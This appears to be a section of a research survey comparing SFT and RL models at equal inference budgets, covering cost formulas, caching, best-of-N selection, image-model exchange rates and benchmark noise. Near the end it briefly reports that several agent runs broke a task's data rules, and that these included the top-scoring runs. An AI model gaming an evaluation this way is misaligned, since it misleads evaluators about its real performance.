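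The software and settings used to run a model can change its score without further training. Wei and colleagues list GPT-4o at 23.2% in SWE-agent, a free-running agent program, and 38.8% in a pipeline called Agentless, which also selects among several patches. The October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet has published scores of 49.0%, 50.8% and 53.0% in three different systems. Raising DeepSWE-Preview's context limit from 64,000 to 128,000 tokens increases its one-attempt score from 42.2% to 43.2%.

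Repeated attempts can also be hidden in an SFT agent's training data. For the dataset behind Together AI's *CoderForge-Preview*, a 480-billion-parameter Qwen3-Coder model made eight attempts at each problem from two of the sources and four at each problem from another. The developers kept only the attempts that passed every test. This is best-of-N with a perfect judge, applied once to the teacher's attempts before training. The R2E-Gym data is similar. It contains 3,321 successful attempts on 2,048 of the 4,578 tasks, and no examples from the tasks where Claude 3.5 Sonnet never succeeded.

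## Comparisons at equal inference cost

Two models that make eight attempts each can use very different amounts of compute. One may write longer answers or call more tools, and the selector that picks among the attempts needs compute too. A comparison at matched compute sets the same limit on tokens, money or time per task for both systems, and lets each make as many attempts as fit within it.

### Why a long attempt costs so much

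At every turn, an agent's software sends the model the whole conversation so far, including earlier commands and their output. If the conversation starts with S tokens and each turn adds d more, a model that takes T turns reads

$$TS + d\,\frac{T(T-1)}{2}$$

tokens in total. The second term grows roughly with the square of T, so tripling the number of turns can multiply the reading by almost nine.

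*SWE-Replay* (Ding and Zhang, 2026) reports the number of tokens that agents used for ten attempts per issue on SWE-bench Verified. Gemini 3 Pro used 6.8 million input tokens and about 106,000 output tokens per issue, a ratio of 64 to one. The ratio for Devstral Small 2, a smaller open model, was 115 to one.

Many providers give a discount, called prompt caching, on text that the model has just processed. Srinivasan and Menzies (2026), in *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks*, price a model call as

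$$C = (I-R-W)\,p_I + R\,p_R + W\,p_W + O\,p_O$$

where I is the number of input tokens, R the part that comes from the cache, W the part that the provider stores in it, and O the number of output tokens. Each p is the price per token of that kind.

An invented example shows how this changes a comparison of SFT with RL. An SFT agent takes 20 turns per attempt and an RL agent takes 60. Both start with 4,000 tokens, and each turn adds 300 written by the model and 700 returned by the tools. Input costs $1 per million tokens, cached input $0.10 and output $5, with no extra charge for writing to the cache.

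| Budget | One RL attempt | One SFT attempt | SFT attempts for one RL attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turns | 60 | 20 | 3 |
| Tokens written | 18,000 | 6,000 | 3 |
| Tokens read and written | 2,028,000 | 276,000 | 7.3 |
| Money without caching | $2.10 | $0.30 | 7 |
| Money with caching | $0.35 | $0.08 | 4.5 |

The SFT agent also needs a selector. A verifier that reads each finished attempt one time processes 24,000 tokens per attempt, which costs $0.024. That adds 8% to the cost of an attempt without caching and 31% with it.

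Suppose these agents have the same success rates as the SFT model and RL model A in the 100-task example, where one attempt by model A solves 47.5% of the tasks. As before, the verifier accepts 90% of correct attempts and 20% of wrong ones. Without caching, the price of one RL attempt buys six verified SFT attempts, which solve 48.7% of the tasks. With caching, it buys three, which solve 42.1%. Which agent scores higher therefore depends on the provider's caching discount, which is unrelated to how either agent was trained.

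RL doesn't always make attempts longer. At the same token limit, DeepScaleR left far fewer answers unfinished than its SFT starting model, so the SFT model probably uses more compute per attempt and a comparison at equal compute would favour RL.

### Turns, tokens, money and time

Turns are easy to count and cap, but a turn that reads 4,000 tokens counts the same as one that reads 60,000. Token counts reflect that difference and don't depend on prices. But a plain token count weights re-read and written tokens equally, even though re-read tokens are cheaper. In Ding and Zhang's measurements, Devstral Small 2 read more than twice as many tokens per issue as Gemini 3 Pro but cost about half as much ($1.53 against $2.88).

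Measuring inference cost in money reflects what a user pays, but prices depend on the provider and the date. Srinivasan and Menzies used the recorded tokens to recalculate the cost of runs on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public collection of agent results. The published cost of one run was 11.7 times their figure, apparently because the leaderboard had counted cached tokens twice. The published costs of some runs of OpenAI's o3 appeared five times too high only because OpenAI had since cut its prices.

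Inference cost also depends on the software around the model. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026), in *Identical Runs, Different Results*, gave the same job to the same model through two agent programs. At list prices, a run cost $0.08 through pi and $1.86 through Claude Code. Most of the gap came from how much of the input the provider served from its cache.

Independent attempts can finish sooner because they can run in parallel. If the user has enough hardware and each turn takes equally long, seven of the SFT attempts in the example would finish in about a third of the time of the single RL attempt. Run one after another, they would take more than twice as long as the RL attempt.

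Ding and Zhang's method keeps earlier trajectories and starts new attempts from a promising step in one of them instead of from scratch. With Gemini 3 Pro, this cut the cost of ten attempts from $2.88 to $2.38 and solved about the same share of issues (75.6% against 75.4%). Attempts that share a beginning aren't independent, so the usual formula for pass@N doesn't apply to them.

A language model judge can cost more to run than the agent. When Ding and Zhang had a language model choose the restart points on a 50-issue subset, the judge cost $1.87 per issue and the agent cost $1.44. That system solved 54% of the issues, compared with 56% when restart points were picked at random, which costs nothing.

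### Budget-aware evaluation in 2024

In *Reasoning in Token Economies*, Wang, Jain and colleagues (2024) made an early case for comparing methods at equal inference cost. They noticed that new prompting strategies often used many more model calls than the baselines they beat, so they ran seven strategies on five datasets and plotted accuracy against the number of queries and the number of tokens.

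The baseline was self-consistency, in which the model answers a question several times independently and the most common answer is chosen. Each strategy could use up to 20 queries or 10,000 tokens per question. In multi-agent debate, six copies of a model answered, read one another's answers and revised their own, using 18 queries over three rounds. Reflexion, in which a model criticises its failed attempt and tries again, used 19 queries.

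At equal budgets, self-consistency usually matched or beat the more elaborate methods. Debate was identical to self-consistency for the first six queries but gained less from each query after that. Debate's answers grew more alike with each round, so a shared mistake could persist.

Tree-of-Thoughts, which searches over partial solutions and has the model judge which ones to continue, was an exception. On the arithmetic puzzle Game of 24, it clearly beat self-consistency at equal budgets with GPT-4 but lost to it with GPT-3.5. A method that uses more compute per answer can therefore be worth using, though it may need a stronger model.

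### Many single calls against one agent run

The most direct test of how to spend a fixed budget on code came in May 2026. Dong and Shigida (2026), in *When Independent Sampling Outperforms Agentic Reasoning*, took 216 problems from Codeforces, a competitive-programming site, that appeared after the release of the models they tested. They capped spending at $2 per problem and, in a separate comparison, capped the number of model calls at 50. Each model spent its budget in three ways:

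- independent attempts, each a single call that returns a complete program;
- one run of SWE-agent, which can write, run and debug code in a terminal;
- three independent SWE-agent runs with a third of the money each.

Independent attempts solved more problems than either agent setting at every spending level, for every model and in all three difficulty divisions, even though the agent runs used prompt caching. Independent attempts also solved more problems per model call, so the high price of long contexts can't fully explain the gap.

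Dong and Shigida had GPT-4.1 classify what went wrong in the failed runs. The most common weakness, at 19.3%, was an algorithm too slow for the problem. Another 7.4% kept changing details of a wrong approach without reconsidering it. A new attempt might start with a better approach.

The scoring favored the independent attempts because a problem counted as solved if any of them passed Codeforces' official judge (pass@N), while a single agent run could submit only its final program. If an imperfect selector had to choose which attempt to submit, the independent attempts would lose some of their lead.

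Dong and Shigida also derived a rule for spending a budget on one task. If an attempt succeeds with probability p and costs c, then k attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^k. Taking logarithms turns this product into a sum, so with a large budget the best attempt to repeat is the one with the highest value of

$$\frac{-\ln(1-p)}{c}$$

It follows that an attempt costing r times as much as a cheap one with success rate p₁ is worth buying only if its own success rate is at least

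$$1-(1-p_1)^r$$

In the worked example, an RL attempt without caching costs seven times as much as an SFT attempt. To be better at equal cost, the RL agent would have to succeed 79% of the time on a task that the SFT agent solves 20% of the time, but only 6.8% of the time on a task that the SFT agent solves 1% of the time. The more expensive model can therefore be the better choice for hard tasks but not for moderately difficult ones, even if it has the higher success rate on both.

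The rule assumes that the user can recognise success and that p and c stay fixed. It also covers only one task at a time. Over a whole benchmark, a mixture of models may do better if each is good at different tasks.

The same reasoning applies to the length of an agent run. On one easy problem, which Claude Sonnet 4 solved in a single call just under 30% of the time, the agent's cost grew almost quadratically with the number of calls, while its success rate rose much more slowly. Past some length, starting a new run is therefore cheaper than continuing.

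Dong and Shigida don't extend their result to software engineering, where an agent has to find and open the right files before it can fix anything. They also tested only one agent program. Both sides of each comparison used the same model, so the study compares ways to use an inference budget, not the effects of SFT or RL.

### How many base images is one RL image worth?

*How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (Bhatnagar, 2026) provides the fullest measurement of an exchange rate, in image generation. It compares Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, a text-to-image model, with a public version that other researchers had trained further with RL, so the baseline is a base model rather than an SFT model. The RL reward came from GenEval, a benchmark that uses an object detector to check whether the right objects, counts, colours and positions appear.

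Bhatnagar wrote 398 new prompts in the same style and used two automatic judges, a vision-language model and a different object detector. An image counted as correct only if both judges passed it. A single image from the base model was correct for 41.2% of the prompts, and a single image from the RL-trained model was correct for 68.0%.

| How the base model's image was picked | Correct with 16 images per prompt | Images needed to match one RL image |
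|---|---|---|
| Perfect picker (uses the judges' verdicts) | 75.6% | 7.5 |
| Vision-language model with 8 billion parameters | 58.8% | More than 32 |
| CLIPScore | 47.2% | More than 32 |
| PickScore | 46.5% | More than 32 |

The exchange rate of 7.5 has a 95% interval of 5.9 to 10.0, but it applies only to a picker that isn't available in practice. With the best practical picker in the table, best-of-16 was 9.3 points behind a single RL image, and doubling the number of images to 32 narrowed the gap by only 1.5 points. Bhatnagar specified this test in a written plan before generating any test images, so the results can't have influenced the choice of N = 16.

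### The judges disagreed, so people checked

Best-of-16 was 9.6 points behind with the detector alone as the judge and 2.0 points ahead with the vision-language judge alone, though the 2.0-point lead is small enough to be chance.

Three people who weren't authors then labelled images without knowing which model had generated them. They found best-of-16 behind by 5.5 points in one check (95% interval 0.8 to 10.3) and by 6.5 points in a second check on newly generated images. Using a picker almost five times larger narrowed the second gap to 2.3 points, though part of that improvement may be due to chance.

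The labels also showed why the automatic judges were wrong. The detector judge resembled the reward used in RL. Among images that people had labeled correct, it accepted 89.7% of those from the RL model but 78.9% of those picked from the base model's 16 images. The vision-language judge resembled the picker. It accepted 34.7% of the wrong best-of-16 images but only 18.8% of the wrong RL images, because the picker had already chosen images whose mistakes such a model tends to overlook. A coding comparison could go wrong in the same way if the final judge resembled either the RL reward or the picker.

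### Prompts that ask for a position

The average hides two very different groups of prompts. About a fifth ask for one object to be in a particular place relative to another, such as a green laptop left of a pink pizza. The table gives the base model's result minus that of one RL image, in percentage points, as judged by people:

| Who picked the base image | All 398 prompts | 319 without a position | 79 with a position |
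|---|---|---|---|
| 8-billion-parameter picker, from 16 | −5.5 | +2.2 | −36.7 |
| The same, second check | −6.5 | +1.6 | −39.2 |
| 38-billion-parameter picker, from 16 | −2.3 | +5.6 | −34.2 |
| Perfect picker, from 8 | −9.3 | +0.3 | −48.1 |
| Perfect picker, from 32 | −4.8 | +4.1 | −40.5 |
| A person, from up to 8 | 0.0 | +10.0 | −40.5 |

When the prompt did not specify a position, a person found a correct image among three base images for 76.2% of prompts, and a single RL image was correct for 75.9%. When it did, a person found a correct image among eight base images for only 51.9% of prompts, while a single RL image was correct for 92.4%. The overall figure therefore depends on how many position prompts the test set contains. The last row is weaker evidence than the others because one person judged the base images for each prompt in sequence, which may have favoured the base model.

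The RL model also solved some prompts that the base model didn't solve with repeated sampling. With up to 128 tries each, the RL model solved 20 prompts that the base model missed, and the base model solved 3 that the RL model missed. Bhatnagar then gave the base model 1,024 tries at each of the 20, and it solved half of them. Eight of the other ten asked for a position and unusual colours. The base model may still be able to solve some of these ten, because people checked only the images that the automatic judges had passed.

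This differs from the mathematics results, where the RL models more often lost rare successes than gained new ones. The difference may be partly because a picture's layout forms early. On 33 prompts with large gains from RL, using the RL model for only the first 8 of 40 steps and the base model for the rest kept 89% of the gain. The KL relation between best-of-N and RL, assuming the same change in the odds of success on every prompt, predicted that the RL model would get 61.5% correct, but it got 68.0%.

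### The same comparison up to 128 images

*Do Visual RL Gains Scale at Test Time?* (Wang and Ying, 2026) compares an image model with RL-trained versions of it at up to 128 images per prompt. Wang and Ying picked images with the metric they also used for scoring, so their results correspond to Bhatnagar's perfect picker.

On GenEval2, a harder set of 800 prompts, the RL model from the same project that Bhatnagar tested scored 0.235 with one image, against 0.180 for the base model. The two were level at 32 images, and at 128 the base model scored 0.685 against 0.666 for the RL model. The RL model fell behind mainly on prompts with many requirements, where RL had hardly improved the first image either.

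On text rendering, by contrast, the RL models stayed ahead, though their lead shrank as N grew. On human-preference scores, their lead barely changed. Wang and Ying also trained a version to maximize a mixture of best-of-k scores instead of the average reward. It scored 0.229 with one image and 0.700 with 128, beating the base model in both cases.

In Bhatnagar's test, the base model hadn't caught up with the RL model by N = 32, even with perfect selection. With the same number of images for both models, the RL model's lead had fallen from 26.8 points to 11.8. The two studies used different prompts and scores, so their results don't contradict each other, but together they make it hard to defend a single crossover point for image models.

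### When RL training pays for itself

The break-even calculation for *SWE-RL* counted attempts, and Bhatnagar's uses measured time. Drawing an image took 1.75 seconds on an A100 graphics processor, and the picker took 0.04 seconds to score it. Best-of-16 took 28.7 seconds per prompt, 16.4 times as long as one RL image. If training takes H processor-hours, it has paid for itself after

$$\frac{3600\,H}{28.7-1.75}$$

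prompts, or about 134,000 for every 1,000 hours. The owner of the RL project's code repository put its training at about 2,000 hours, which would take 267,000 prompts to recover. A newer method needs about 90 hours on a faster processor, and Bhatnagar estimates that it would break even after 36,000.

The break-even point depends heavily on N. On prompts that don't specify a position, a perfect picker needs only about four base images to match the trained model. If that picker used as little compute as the practical one, it would take about 665,000 prompts to offset 1,000 hours of training. The break-even point is hardly relevant for position prompts, because best-of-16 doesn't match the trained model's quality on them.

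For language agents, RL may never save enough money to cover its training cost. In the worked example with caching, three verified SFT attempts cost $0.31 and one RL attempt costs $0.35, so the RL agent costs $0.04 more per task but has a higher success rate.

SFT usually takes much less compute than RL because the model doesn't generate new attempts during training. Starting from a good SFT model can also reduce the compute RL needs. In *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* (2026), SFT followed by 50 steps of RL ended 1.4 points behind a version with 500 steps. The shorter version took 3.6 × 10¹⁹ arithmetic operations, compared with 6.7 × 10¹⁹ and 8.8 × 10¹⁹ for two methods that mix SFT and RL in one run. A full account of SFT's compute would also include generating the teacher model's attempts, which can be expensive when the teacher is a large commercial model.

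### No measured exchange rate for SFT and RL agents

There appears to be no published estimate of how much inference an SFT language agent needs to match an RL-trained one. The scores of R2E-Gym-32B and DeepSWE-Preview, and those of the Nebius agents, only bound the number of attempts needed and don't account for the compute each attempt uses.

*SETA* (2026) trains agents for command-line tasks from Qwen3-8B by both SFT and RL, and reports pass@16. Comparing the two at equal inference cost would also require scores at smaller N, a method for selecting among attempts, and the inference cost per attempt.

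The nearest measurement for language models compares base models with their RL versions. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Base Rollouts to RL Reasoning* (a different Sun from the one behind *SWE-World*), looked for the number of base-model attempts that gives the same pass@N as a given number of RL attempts. They fitted

$$N_{\text{base}} \approx \alpha\,N_{\text{RL}}^{\,\beta}$$

A constant exchange rate means β = 1, the value used for science questions and instruction-following. On MATH-500 the value was β = 0.6, so going from one RL attempt to 16 multiplies the number of base-model attempts needed to match it by only about five. The base model therefore catches up as N grows, as it did in the re-tests of public models.

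These rates need caution because N_base isn't a count of plain attempts. The researchers tried many decoding settings for the base model and matched the best-fitting one to the RL model's default. They fitted the rule with 16 attempts or fewer, and errors on AIME rose to 12.5 points when they extended it to 256. A simple baseline that used the base model's greedy setting predicted the RL scores almost as well as the rule, with an average error of 3.7 points against 3.4.

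### Single attempts or equal budgets?

Researchers disagree about which comparison should count. Wang and colleagues argue that a method deserves credit only if it beats a baseline with an equivalent budget. On this view, an SFT model may use the compute of one RL attempt to make seven short attempts if that works better, because the user pays the same either way. The comparison also counts the extra compute a model uses when RL has taught it to write longer attempts.

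The opposing argument is that a budget comparison measures too many things at once, since its result depends on the selector, the cache, the agent program and current prices as well as on the model weights. Sun and colleagues therefore compare models under the same decoding settings, to separate the effect of training from the gains of a richer search. Of the 24 settings they could compare on MATH-500 with a 7-billion-parameter model, the base model matched or beat its RL version in none with up to four attempts, and in 13 with 16 attempts.

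The argument for comparing models at equal budgets is stronger when choosing a system, and the argument for comparing single attempts is stronger when judging a training method. The single-attempt argument holds only if the evaluator also reports tokens and turns per attempt, because otherwise a gain from better decisions looks the same as a gain from longer attempts. Capping both models at the same length doesn't fully solve this, as DeepScaleR's lead at different token limits showed.

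Some of the disagreement would disappear if developers published success rates across a range of costs. Dong and Shigida's plots do this for the number of problems solved. With such plots, a reader interested in training can compare models on the first attempt, and a reader with $2 to spend per task can compare them at that cost.

### Choosing an agent with limited money

Comparing agents also costs money, because a single benchmark run is noisy and comparisons need repeated runs. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka cite an experiment by Bjarnason and colleagues (2026), who ran six agent configurations ten times each, at two temperatures, on all of SWE-bench Verified. Pass@1 varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on the run. They calculated that confirming a two-point gain takes about 9 runs and a one-point gain about 36. Several of the gaps between SFT and RL agents in the previous section are of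 that size.

Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka studied run-to-run noise on one task, improving a program that predicts flight delays. They ran each of six pairings of agent program and model 52 times and scored the results by AUC, the chance that the program ranks a late flight above an on-time one. The pairings' average scores differed by at most 0.0095, less than the typical standard deviation between identical runs (0.0107). When they compared pairings that used the same model, averaging three runs of each, the worse pairing scored higher 28% to 44% of the time.

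Keeping the best program from several attempts still raised the median score, by 0.0081 with three attempts and by 0.0136 with ten. The smaller model's best of three had a median score of 0.7473, close to the median of 0.7482 for a single attempt by the larger model.

Ten of the 312 runs broke the task's data rules, including the seven with the highest scores, so selecting by score alone would have picked an invalid run. The researchers rejected such runs before choosing the best.

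Srinivasan and Menzies compared the cost and accuracy of agents on 48 issues from SWE-bench Verified. The most accurate run cost $170.78, while a run costing $34.16 had a solve rate 14.6 percentage points lower. With so few issues, that gap isn't statistically significant, but the agents may still differ in accuracy. Five runs of the cheaper agent would cost about the same as one run of the most accurate agent, but the study didn't test whether the best of those five would beat it.

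Hard issues also cost more per attempt, averaging $4.38 for issues that fewer than 30% of the agents solved, compared with $2.59 for issues of medium difficulty. A system that retries until a verifier accepts an attempt will therefore spend the most on the issues it is least likely to solve, and a budget based on the average issue will be too small.

Srinivasan and Menzies recommend successive halving as a cheap way to choose among many agents. The evaluator spends the same small amount on each agent, drops the worse half, and repeats with the survivors. Running all 34 agents on all 48 issues would cost about $5,400. For about $354, successive halving had an 80% chance of picking an affordable agent that the data couldn't distinguish from the best affordable one. The $354 figure comes from a simulation in which the evaluator knew the cost of each attempt in advance. Real evaluators learn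 the cost only afterwards, and without advance knowledge the method had the lowest cost on only four of the seven benchmarks that Srinivasan and Menzies tried.
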